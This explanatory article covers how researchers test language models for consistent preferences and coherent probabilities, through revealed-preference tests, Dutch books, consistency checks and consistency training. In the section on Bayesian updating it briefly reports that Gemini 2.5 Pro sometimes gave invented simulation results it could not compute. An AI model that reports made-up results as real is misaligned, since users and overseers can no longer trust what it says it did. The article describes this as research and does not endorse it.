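However, GPT-3.5 became much less consistent when the researchers presented the same budgets differently. The original prompts gave prices as "1 point = X units". When the researchers changed this to "Y points = 1 unit", the averages fell to between 0.698 and 0.901. When they listed 11 bundles to choose from, the averages fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. People's consistency also fell, but by a smaller amount.

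With the second wording, the model's purchases hardly responded to prices in the choices about risk and time. When it divided money with a stranger, it tended to buy slightly more of whatever was more expensive, as the fruit shopper does. One possible cause is that a larger number means a better deal in the first wording and a worse one in the second. Chen and colleagues speculate that the model reproduced phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split", when the format was unfamiliar. The near-perfect results applied to only one way of writing the question.

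*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) later tested four newer models on the choices about risk and about sharing money. Two of the researchers worked on both studies.

| Model | Average index, risk | Average index, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |

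Listing 21 bundles to choose from, or putting all 25 problems into a single prompt, made the two small models, Qwen and Llama, less consistent, but not GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. The larger models therefore seem to lack at least one of GPT-3.5's weaknesses, though Wang and colleagues didn't retest the reworded prices. Both studies used only two goods. With two goods, a violation always shows up as a direct conflict between two purchases, so neither study could have found a longer chain like the one with the drinks.

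Wen (2025) reported in *Economic Rationality under Specialization* that assigned roles greatly reduce consistency. OpenAI's o1-mini had an average consistency index of 0.916 without a specialist role, 0.298 when prompted to act as an economist, and 0.127 as a biotechnology expert. But it had 99 GARP violations in 100 runs without a specialist role and 88 as a biotechnology expert, so if the roles did harm, they made violations more severe rather than more frequent.

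Some of Wen's averages also don't fit the number of violations. In the table, GPT-3.5 has three violations in 100 runs and an average index of 0.873. Runs without a violation have an index of 1, so the average would have been 0.97 even if the index had been zero in the other three. For the biotechnology expert, at least 12 runs had no violation, and these contribute 0.12 to the average of 0.127. The other 88 would have to average less than 0.01, which would mean spending 100 points while turning down a bundle that cost less than one. An error in the records or the calculation seems more likely. Wang and colleagues gave their four models a range of roles, including occupations, and found no significant effect on any of them.

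*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes results in this field as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o supports the claim about versions, but the evidence that roles matter is weak.

### Betting against a forecaster

For probabilities, the corresponding measure treats each stated probability as a price. If a model gives an event a 40% chance, a bettor can buy a ticket from it, or sell one to it, for 40 cents. The ticket pays $1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a combination of these trades that earns the bettor a profit whatever happens.

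The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of stated probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if a single probability distribution fits all of them. A fitting distribution rules out a Dutch book because every ticket, and therefore every combination of tickets, has an expected profit of zero under that distribution. A combination with an expected profit of zero can't make money in every case.

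To find the best Dutch book, a tester first lists all the possible outcomes in enough detail to determine which events happen in each. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i and bᵢ the number of $1 tickets on it that the bettor buys, with a negative number for tickets sold. The bettor's profit in outcome j is

Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The tester looks for the stakes that make the smallest of these profits as large as possible, while keeping |b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₙ| at 1 or less. Without that limit, the bettor could double the profit by doubling every stake. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves exactly. If the answer is zero, the probabilities are coherent.

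*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from a model's forecasts of a stock's next-day return. The paper measures returns in standard deviations, so a return of 1 is a fairly ordinary rise for that stock.

| Event | Stated probability | Bettor's trade |
|---|---|---|
| Return from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buys a third of a ticket |
| Return from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buys a third of a ticket |
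| Return from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sells a third of a ticket |

The first two events make up the third, but their probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability of the third. The bettor buys tickets on the two parts for $0.2611 and sells a ticket on the whole for $0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a dollar on one of the parts and pays out the same amount on the whole. If it falls outside that range, none of the tickets pays. The bettor makes $0.0111 either way, on tickets with a total face value of one dollar.

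That figure is also the smallest correction that makes the answers coherent when each probability can change by up to the same amount. Raising the two parts by 0.0111 each and lowering the whole by 0.0111 closes the gap of 0.0334. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the guaranteed profit and the smallest correction are always equal.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date, from the second half of 2025. They gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company, and asked for the probability of an event on the next trading day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain ones. They asked each question in a separate session, as would happen if different users had asked.

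All 15 models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were incoherent on average. The most coherent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, had an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per dollar staked. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average of 0.1994, nearly a hundred times as much. Changing each probability by about a fifth of a percentage point would typically make GPT-OSS-120B's answers coherent, while Mistral's would need changes of up to 20 points.

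Rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005. Random sampling wasn't the main cause either, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, which answered 95% of the questions the same way all five times.

The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The Brier scores covered a much narrower range than the profits, from 0.1966 to 0.2157.

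Part of this correlation is mathematically guaranteed. For any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that gets a better total Brier score whatever happens. For a model with Mistral's average profit, this improvement is at least 0.0028 per question, or about a seventh of the difference between the best and worst Brier scores. The rest of the correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Several models had also trained on data from after the forecast dates, which could distort their accuracy scores. A forecaster can also be perfectly coherent but inaccurate, for example by being certain of a single wrong outcome.

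The coherence measure can be calculated without knowing the outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar could also ask GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The average guaranteed profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the average for next-day returns.

### A cup of coffee and a phone battery

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to test how much the wording and choice of questions matter. The model became more coherent when told how often past returns had fallen in each range, but much less coherent when told to count these frequencies itself and then apply its judgement. Naming the company in the prompt also made it less coherent, and adding a news headline made it even less coherent.

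The researchers then inserted short notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of the seven notes made the model significantly less coherent, and the worst raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold.

The two notes with the largest effects were one expressing optimism about the stock and one saying, "my gut says the probability is around 70%". The second note explains part of the incoherence. It accompanied all 14 questions, so the requester in effect gave the same 70% to an event and to its opposite. Suppose a model would otherwise answer 30% for an event and 70% for its opposite. If it moves each answer a tenth of the way towards the requester's figure, it answers 34% and 70%, which add up to 104%. This explanation does not apply to the remark about coffee.

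When the researchers asked all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently give coherent answers when it receives all the questions together. But few users who want to know about one range of returns would ask about every possible range.

Questions that link two stocks or several days produced more incoherence. Adding events can never lower the guaranteed profit, so some increase was to be expected. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets with equal numbers of events, some where the joint events added up to one of the single-stock or single-day events and some where they didn't. The profit was higher in the sets where they did, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

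### Ten smaller checks

The linear program covers every implication of the answers it is given, but it needs a complete list of possible outcomes. Four days with four ranges each have 256 outcomes, which is manageable, but twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions have more than a million. For a varied set of questions about politics, science and sport, it's easier to check selected relations between the answers.

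*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten relations of this kind. For example, the negation check requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. The conditional check requires the probability of A times the probability of B if A happens to equal the probability of both.

Paleka and colleagues also measure failures by a bettor's guaranteed profit, but with a different market rule, which makes errors near 0% and 100% more expensive. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the measure is

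−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Suppose one model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, while another gives 89% and 1%. Each total is ten points away from 100%, so Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives both models 0.05. Paleka and colleagues' measure gives the first 0.010 and the second 0.057. Their measure seems better suited to rare disasters, because raising a risk from 1% to 11% usually matters more than raising it from 50% to 60%.

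A result of 0.01 or more counted as a failure. By that standard, o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of negation checks on questions from forecasting sites and 56% of the checks that only reworded a question.

Across the models tested, the conditional check correlated most strongly with accuracy. Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that failed it more badly were, if anything, more accurate. The conditional check is also harder to pass with a simple rule. Answering 50% to everything passes the negation check but fails the conditional one, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

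Paleka and colleagues also tried to correct forecasts by having GPT-4o-mini answer a question and several related ones, then adjusting the answers to make them consistent. The corrected forecasts were more consistent on the relations used for the correction, but not reliably on others, and they didn't reliably become more accurate. This is compatible with the guarantee that a coherent set of probabilities exists with a better score. The guarantee applies to the total for the whole set, so the forecast someone wanted can get worse while the related ones improve.

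### Do models change their probabilities correctly?

To be consistent over time, forecasts also have to follow Bayes' rule as new evidence arrives. Suppose a protein is equally likely to belong to class A or class B, and a test is positive for 80% of class A proteins and 20% of class B proteins. After one positive result, the probability of class A should be 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. After a second, independent positive result, it should be 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

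In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) first tested whether models' probabilities were coherent before the models received new evidence. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B related questions about future events, with 30 scenarios for each model. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in the same conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and to a single scenario for Gemma.

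This agrees with Andrews and Sarkar's result for questions asked together. But a model that has just answered 70% for an event can subtract that from 100% to get 30% for the opposite event. Coherence within a conversation therefore shows that the model can apply the rules of probability to answers already in the conversation, but it is weaker evidence that the model assigned those probabilities before it was asked.

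The researchers then tested updating in two games. In a version of Twenty Questions, a model tried to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. The researchers compared the model's probabilities with those that Bayes' rule gives from its own estimates of how well each animal fits each answer. This tests consistency because the reference comes from the model. In the other game, ProteinWorld, a model had to classify an invented protein from the results of experiments. The prompt supplied all the relevant probabilities, so this game has an answer key.

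Without a reasoning mode, all five models tested updated poorly in both games. By the end, they assigned the true answer a probability over 30 percentage points lower than a perfect Bayesian player would have. The three models that had a reasoning mode improved greatly when they used it. Gemma 4 31B was then mostly consistent for up to ten questions about the animal, and it matched the perfect player in the simple version of ProteinWorld.

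A harder version required calculations with no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it sometimes reported invented results instead. When it could write and run code, its answers were close to the correct probabilities. Some failures to update are therefore failures of calculation, which a suitable tool can fix.

### Beliefs and attitudes to risk together

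A model could state coherent probabilities and make consistent purchases, but still ignore its probabilities when it invests. Andrews's third measure comes from a theorem that economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. It uses investments whose payouts depend on uncertain events, and doesn't require asking the investor for a probability.

Suppose one claim pays $10 if it rains tomorrow, and another pays $10 if it stays dry. An investor makes two choices, with the same information about the weather each time.

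| Choice | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 | $3 | 20 | 10 | $150 |
| 2 | $5 | $5 | 45 | 55 | $500 |

These purchases satisfy GARP. The investor could have afforded the first bundle at the second choice, but the second bundle would have cost $435 at the first choice, when the investor spent $150. Some utility function over pairs of claims therefore fits these purchases.

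The two choices don't fit any single belief about the weather, however, if the investor dislikes risk. In the first choice, the investor already has more money coming if it rains, so an extra $10 is worth less to them in rain than in dry weather. Paying twice as much for a rain claim therefore makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. In the second choice, the investor buys more dry claims than rain claims when both have the same price, which makes sense only if dry weather is at least as likely as rain.

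Echenique explains that someone who arranges to have more money in one situation than another must think the first is more likely or be able to buy money there at a lower price. Some belief can always explain a single choice. Echenique and Saito's condition combines comparisons from several choices so that the unknown beliefs cancel out. Each comparison pairs a larger payout with a smaller one. In the combined list, each situation must appear as often on the larger side as on the smaller side, and so must each choice. The test divides the price of each larger payout by the price of the smaller one and multiplies the results. If any such list gives a product greater than 1, no combination of one belief and one risk-averse utility function fits the choices. Here the product is (6 ÷ 3) × (5 ÷ 5), or 2.

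If no such list has a product above 1, a suitable belief and utility function exist. A linear program can check this without going through the lists one by one.

Andrews adds a measure of how serious a violation is, which works much like Afriat's index. It ignores differences between payouts that fall below a threshold, and raises the threshold until no conflict remains. In this example, the investor's 45 rain claims in the second choice are about 82% of the 55 dry claims. Once the test ignores differences of that size, only the first choice is left and the conflict disappears. The index is therefore about 0.82, and the penalty (1 minus the index) is about 0.18.

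A violation can be reasonable. The investor might need the first $200 to repair a leaking roof if it rains, and so buy rain claims first when money is short. Echenique and Saito have a more general condition that allows for such needs. The original condition also excludes ambiguity aversion, so the models that avoided the unknown urn in Tak and colleagues' study might fail it for the same reason many people would. Andrews mentions weaker tests that permit this caution.

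*Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) describes an experiment that applied tests of this kind to people's investment choices. Nobody seems to have applied them to a language model. Andrews wrote in August 2026 that no such test appeared to exist, and Andrews and Sarkar's later study covers only probabilities. The nearest evidence Andrews cites is a study by Yamin and colleagues, who found that the probabilities language models stated didn't fully explain their decisions.

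## Can a system pass without having stable preferences?

A language model that always names the first gamble can pass a transitivity test if the tester combines its answers to the two orders of each question. A model can also pass in other ways without having a ranking that stays the same under irrelevant changes. The test may be too easy, or the answers may be consistent only because they are uninformative. The prompt may supply the goal. The model may also have seen the questions before, or its developers may have trained it to pass.

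### How often would a random shopper pass?

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker imagined shoppers who spend their whole budget but divide it between two goods at random, with every split equally likely. On average, they spend half on each good. With $10 to spend on apples and pears, they buy an average of five apples when apples cost $1 and two and a half when apples cost $2. Demand falls as the price rises, as it would if the shoppers had sensible preferences, though they have none. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* traces how experimenters later used these shoppers as a benchmark.

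Bronars used random shoppers in 1987 to measure the statistical power of revealed-preference tests, which is the chance that a test catches a chooser who doesn't meet its standard. For GARP, Bronars's measure is the share of these shoppers whose purchases violate the axiom.

A shopper who chooses at random would pass the two-week fruit-shopping test 89% of the time. Apples cost $1 and pears $2 in the first week, and the shop swaps the prices in the second. Each week the shopper splits $10 at random between the two fruits and can buy fractions of a fruit. The purchases conflict if each week's bundle was affordable in the other week. The first week's bundle is affordable in the second week only if it contains at most 3⅓ apples, which happens one time in three because any number up to ten is equally likely. The second week's bundle has the same chance of being affordable in the first week, so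 the purchases conflict one time in nine.

More purchases make the test harder to pass by chance. If the shopper makes n random purchases at each set of prices, the chance of passing is 1 − [1 − (2/3)ⁿ]².

| Total purchases | Random shoppers who pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | 89% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 3% |

The budgets also have to cross for anyone to fail the test. If the shopper has $18 to spend in the second week instead of $10, the two purchases conflict only if the shopper spends almost everything on apples that week, and 97% of random shoppers pass. With more than $20, nobody can fail, because no bundle that uses up the second budget was affordable in the first week. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) note in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* that tests on yearly household spending can be weak for this reason, since incomes grow while relative prices change little.

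A pass rate therefore means little without the pass rate of random choosers. Andreoni and colleagues give both for two experiments with people. In the experiment on sharing money, 91% of participants satisfied GARP, against 25% of random choosers. In the one on gambles, the figures were 56% and 9%. *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* (Beatty and Crawford, 2011) uses a measure of predictive success that, in its simplest form, subtracts the random pass rate from the actual one. That gives 66 points for the sharing experiment and 47 for the gambles. In the two-week fruit test, a group that passed every time would score only 11.

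Scores on Afriat's index need a baseline too. Random choosers averaged 0.88 in the sharing experiment and 0.82 in the one on gambles, but only 0.60 in a simulation for *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*. An average of 0.85 would be worse than random on the sharing experiment's budgets but far better than random on the physician study's. The baseline can also vary within one study. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), random choosers pass one test 43% of the time and another about once in ten million attempts. Allowing up to two errors raises their pass rate on one of the tests from 9% to 41%.

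*Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) reverses the burden of proof. The usual test assumes that a consumer maximises utility until the purchases show otherwise, so a consumer can easily pass a weak test. The paper's test assumes random behaviour, and concludes that the consumer approximately maximises utility only if the purchases are too consistent to be explained by random behaviour.

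A model that beats random choosers isn't just lucky, but it may still be following a simple habit. A model that always answers "50 and 50" when dividing 100 points between two goods gets a perfect index of 1, because someone maximising the product of the two quantities would buy the same bundles. So does a model that spends everything on the first good in the list. Testers can catch these habits by swapping the order of the goods and including questions where the habit gives an absurd result, such as spending half of a vegetarian's budget on meat.

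Andreoni and colleagues object to the random benchmark for a related reason. If real choices cluster far from the point where the budgets cross, a test that catches most random choosers may rarely catch a real one. They suggest building artificial participants by taking each answer from a different real participant. When Chen and colleagues did this for their spending tests, 95% to 99.8% of the artificial participants built from different people's answers violated GARP, compared with only 8% to 26% of those built from different runs of GPT-3.5.

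Nearly all random choosers failed on these budgets, so the budgets weren't too easy. The more likely explanation is that the runs were so similar that exchanging answers between them changed little. That similarity is some evidence of a stable pattern, though a fixed habit would produce it too. It also means that 100 runs of one model are much less informative than 100 separate subjects.

### Indifferent, undecided or certain of everything

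A model that answers "Indifferent" to every question satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same number fits its answers. Afriat's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that a shopper could always find a slightly different bundle they prefer. Without that assumption, the same constant function would fit any purchases, so nobody could fail. In a test with gambles, the tester has to report how often the model called two options equal, and whether it did so even when one was plainly better.

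A model can also pass a probability check with uninformative answers. Answering 50% to everything passes the negation check, but it does badly on a richer set of questions, such as Andrews and Sarkar's 14 events built from four ranges of stock returns. The four ranges would have a total probability of 200%. A bettor could sell the model a quarter of a $1 ticket on each range, collect 50 cents and pay out 25. That guaranteed profit of $0.25 is larger than a bettor could make against any of the 15 models Andrews and Sarkar tested.

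Adding events to a Dutch book test doesn't help expose a model that is certain of everything. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is sure that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No set of events allows a Dutch book against this forecaster.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, found signs of this in a real model. The study tested SmolLM3 and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 600 sets of related claims, some about real capitals, mountains and rivers and others about invented things. It again measured incoherence by a bettor's guaranteed profit per unit staked. Dragonevskiy had decided in advance that a median below 0.05 for every model would mean there was too little incoherence to be worth studying. All four medians were below 0.05, and the 7-billion-parameter model's was 0.0001.

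Dragonevskiy then measured the confidence of the answers on a scale from 0 (a probability of 50%) to 1 (complete certainty), where 89% scores about 0.5 and 95% about 0.7. The 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 1 almost everywhere. Knowledge can't explain that much confidence in claims about invented things, for which a reasonable answer is often near 50%. SmolLM3's scores were more sensible, at 0.34 to 0.48 higher for claims about real things than for claims about invented ones.

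Asking the same question in another form exposed the problem. For 13% of claims, the 7-billion-parameter model's probability differed by more than 50 percentage points between a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. Its answers about capitals and people's ages were almost perfectly coherent. But when it was asked which of two mountains was higher or which of two rivers was longer, a bettor could make a median profit of 0.43 to 0.48 from each pair of reworded or negated questions, out of a possible 0.5. The overall median did not show this, because a model that is certain of everything automatically passes many of the other checks.

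### Goals that come from the prompt

A goal in the prompt, such as Tak and colleagues' instruction to maximise monetary gain, can turn a test of preferences into a test of arithmetic and instruction-following. A model can answer a thousand questions consistently by following such an instruction, or one to avoid risk, but a spreadsheet could do the same, so passing doesn't show that the model has stable preferences of its own.

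Buchanan and Foster specified no goal and asked only which portfolio the model preferred. They wanted to measure a model's default attitude when an instruction is incomplete, such as a request to invest someone's savings that doesn't mention risk. They distinguish this from reasoning toward a goal the user has specified.

It is also useful to test whether a model follows instructions, since someone who has told an assistant to avoid risk cares more about whether it complies than about what it would have done otherwise. But testers should report these results separately from results on the model's default preferences. To tell the two apart, they can ask the same questions with no goal, with one goal and with the opposite goal. If the model's choices reverse along with the goal, its consistency under instruction is not evidence about its defaults. If its choices don't change at all, the model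 may have a firm preference, but it is ignoring its user.

Roles can supply goals in the same way. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, so that all the answers belong to a single decision-maker. The role "You are a forecaster" doesn't determine the model's probabilities, but "You are an investor who wants the highest possible return" determines most of its choices in advance.

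### Gambles the model may have read about

Allais's and Ellsberg's puzzles appear in many textbooks and articles, which usually explain what most people choose and why those choices violate an axiom. A model may have learned either the popular answers or the ones that satisfy the axiom from these texts, so it could fail or pass the test by reciting them.

The remedy is to keep the structure of a question and change everything recognisable about it. Allais's 100 tickets could become 100 equally likely growing seasons, and the prizes tonnes of wheat. One seed yields 10 tonnes in every season, while another yields 50 tonnes in ten seasons, 10 tonnes in 89 and nothing in one. The probabilities and the ratio between the prizes are the same as in Allais's first pair of gambles. A model's preferences about wheat may reasonably differ from its preferences about millions of dollars, so the tester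 should compare how often it breaks independence in each version, not whether it picks the same option. If it is consistent about the famous gambles but inconsistent about several disguised versions, memorisation is a likely explanation.

The evidence that a system can pass without stable preferences is still indirect. GPT-3.5 was almost perfectly consistent in Chen and colleagues' spending tests, but its consistency fell sharply when they changed how the prompt stated prices. The model may have been relying on familiar wording, or the new wording may simply have been more confusing.

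Memory can also distort forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar point out that if a model had memorised what a stock did on a given day, it could answer 0 or 1 to every question about that day and have zero incoherence. They chose dates after the release of GPT-OSS-120B, so memory can't explain why it was the most coherent model. The models trained on later data might have had an unfair advantage, but they were still less coherent.

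### Training a model to be consistent

Andrews proposes using violations as a training signal. Developers would generate questions, collect the model's answers and calculate a penalty, such as the bettor's guaranteed profit for probabilities or 1 minus Afriat's index for purchases. They would then adjust the model to reduce

ordinary training error + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much consistency counts. In the stock example where two parts added up to less than the whole, training would push the parts up and the whole down until they agreed, and nobody would have to know the right probabilities. Andrews suggests including several wordings of each question, so that contradictions between wordings count, and perhaps using a second model to search for questions that the first one gets wrong.

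Dragonevskiy has an argument for why consistency may not come from ordinary training alone. Suppose that half the authors in the training text believe a claim and half deny it, but 75% of those who write formally believe it and only 25% of those who write informally do. A model that predicts this text perfectly will put the claim at 75% in a formal conversation and 25% in an informal one. A bettor can buy a $1 ticket for 25 cents in one conversation, sell it for 75 in the other and keep the difference. More text from the same authors wouldn't help, because the model is already predicting them correctly. (It would be reasonable to treat an author's style as evidence of what that author believes. But a user's style is no evidence about whether the claim is true.)

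In the training experiment, Dragonevskiy started from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. One group of models trained only on true-or-false facts. Another also received a penalty equal to the most a bettor could profit by betting on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two formats. The penalty reduced the median profit from negations to 0.003, compared with 0.331 without it.

But two of the four runs had collapsed. Their accuracy on questions that required a chain of comparisons had fallen to chance. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, every probability was 50%. In the other, the probabilities were extreme and consistent with each other but no longer matched the truth. A bettor can't exploit either kind, so the penalty did nothing to prevent them.

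Dragonevskiy then added a calibration term, which penalises the squared difference between a probability and the truth for claims whose truth is known. Eight of ten runs were now stable. Of the other two, one had clearly deteriorated and one just missed the accuracy threshold. The median profit from negations was 0.0015. The average profit from changing the format was 0.041, compared with 0.116 without either addition. The calibration term alone didn't reduce the profit from changing the format, so the bettor was needed for that reduction.

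The calibration term may not be the only reason for the stability. The new runs also kept the best version of each model from several points in training, and most of them gave less weight to the bettor's profit. One of four runs with the larger, 7-billion-parameter model still collapsed, though four later runs with adjusted settings did not.

Buchanan and Foster trained for a particular preference instead of consistency in general. They chose two targets for Llama 3.1 8B's risk aversion, β, one of 0.0001 (almost indifferent to risk) and one of 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how strongly a chooser with the target β should favour one over the other, and adjusted the model until its scores matched. On new pairs, the estimated values of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456. (The article says that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals, but its own standard errors put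 them just outside. The differences are too small to matter to an investor.)

Suppose these two models must choose between a portfolio with an average return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another with 10% and 40%. The formula predicts that the first model will take the riskier portfolio and the second the safer one. Both models treat identical portfolios almost equally, while the original Llama treated them less equally. The results on other measures are mixed. The model with almost no risk aversion became perfectly transitive, while the more cautious model's transitivity fell from 0.994 to 0.958.

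### Is such training a good idea?

The best argument for training models to be consistent is that contradictions cost users money or leave them without usable advice, and training can remove many of them. Consistency training may also prevent damage from other training. In Dragonevskiy's experiment, models trained only on facts became less coherent about chains of comparisons than the original model, while those trained with the bettor and the calibration term became more coherent.

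The evidence for better accuracy is weaker. In the stable version of the experiment, models with the penalty got 84.8% of new factual questions right, against 83.2% for those without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Dragonevskiy also tried correcting the original model's answers without training, by moving them to the nearest coherent probabilities. When two answers disagree, this can make the more accurate one worse. Accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points on claims and their negations but fell by 3.3 points on reworded claims.

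Training for consistency could even make a system more harmful, because consistent goals can still be terrible. A system that pursues a bad goal one day and abandons it the next will do less harm than one that keeps pursuing it. Such training could also remove useful flexibility. If developers penalised every difference between conversations, a model would learn to give the retiree and the 25-year-old the same advice about shares. Fixing the role within each batch avoids this only if the facts about the user are fixed too.

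Training also weakens the benchmark, because a good score may show only that the training worked on the kind of check it used. Dragonevskiy tested this with a version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 that had trained on the phrase "it is not the case that", replacing it with "it is false that". The median profit was 0.0000076 with the old phrase and 0.0052 with the new one. Most of the improvement carried over, since 0.0052 is still 24 times lower than the figure for a model without the penalty. But a tester who used only the old phrase would have thought the model several hundred times more coherent than it was.

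The case for training seems stronger for probabilities than for preferences. Known facts can keep probabilities informative, but no comparable facts exist about how much risk to take or how to divide a budget. A model that always answers "50 and 50" would avoid any penalty for violating GARP. Buchanan and Foster avoided this problem by choosing the preference themselves. Developers who don't want to choose one will need other evidence that the model's choices are useful.

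### What should testers report?

Anyone who publishes a consistency score can make it much easier to interpret by reporting the following:

- How random choosers score on the same questions, and how a few simple habits do, such as splitting everything evenly or always naming the first option.
- How often the model called options equal and how confident its probabilities were, with separate figures for questions that it could and couldn't know the answer to.
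- The full prompt, including any role or goal, and the results without the goal.
- Results for different wordings and orders, before any averaging, and for disguised versions of well-known questions.
- Whether the model's developers trained it on similar checks, as far as anyone outside the company can tell. If they did, the score should come from wordings and relations that the training didn't include.
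- How the software read the answers, and how many it discarded.

The last item can matter as much as any other. Dragonevskiy had to discard a whole run because one of the Russian answer letters matched the start of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the model's answers. A filter for unusable responses missed the error, and it was found only because the model's answers seemed to contradict each other when the same question appeared in another format.

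## Do consistent choices carry over to new choices and to action?

If a model passes a consistency test that rules out luck, simple habits and memorised answers, researchers can fit a utility function that describes its answers well. But the function only summarises the model's forced choices. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the model wants to know what it will do next, so the function is useful to them only if it also predicts new choices or actions.

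To show that consistent choices carry over, researchers have to fit utilities to a model's choices and then use them to predict behaviour that wasn't part of the fit. This behaviour may be similar to the original questions, such as a choice between two options that the model hasn't compared before. It may also be very different, such as how good an essay the model writes when a good essay will bring about something it ranks highly. Researchers have found plenty of transfer to similar choices but very little to behaviour that is very different.

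### A kayak, a tax and an asteroid

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that language models have stable values. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as the model receiving a kayak, the United States introducing a carbon tax, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some, concentrating on pairs whose utilities seemed close.

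They turned the answers into utilities with a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It resembles Buchanan and Foster's random utility model, but the noise follows an ordinary bell curve. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

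P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] ÷ √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 2, a pet parrot 1 and a gift of $10 zero, each with a variance of ½. The formula gives the kayak an 84% chance of beating the parrot, and the parrot an 84% chance of beating the $10. It also predicts that the kayak will beat the $10 about 98% of the time, which a tester can check.

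Evidence for stable values has to come from predicting held-out answers, since the averages would form a ranking anyway. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities made these predictions more accurately for larger models. The chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell sharply with model size and was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for choices made by coin toss. Larger models were also more decisive, which the researchers treat as growing completeness, although the completeness axiom allows indifference.

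A preference for one answer letter can't explain these results, because it would give every outcome the same utility once the researchers combined the two orders. The large models usually picked the same outcome in both orders. When they didn't, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow ties. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities also correlated strongly across seven languages, different option labels, prompts with typing errors and prompts full of software-debugging text.

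The researchers also tested whether the utility of a gamble matched the average utility of its outcomes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, even when the question gave no probabilities. For example, a capable model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of its utilities for wins by the possible candidates. The size of such gaps had a correlation of −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning.

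If a model's choices between gambles fit the average utilities of the gambles' outcomes, that is better evidence than the lack of cycles, because the fit depends on the spacing of the utilities as well as their order. Cubing every utility would keep the ranking of the outcomes the same but change the averages for gambles. The method estimates the spacing from how often a model picks one outcome over another, and doesn't force that spacing to fit the model's choices between gambles.

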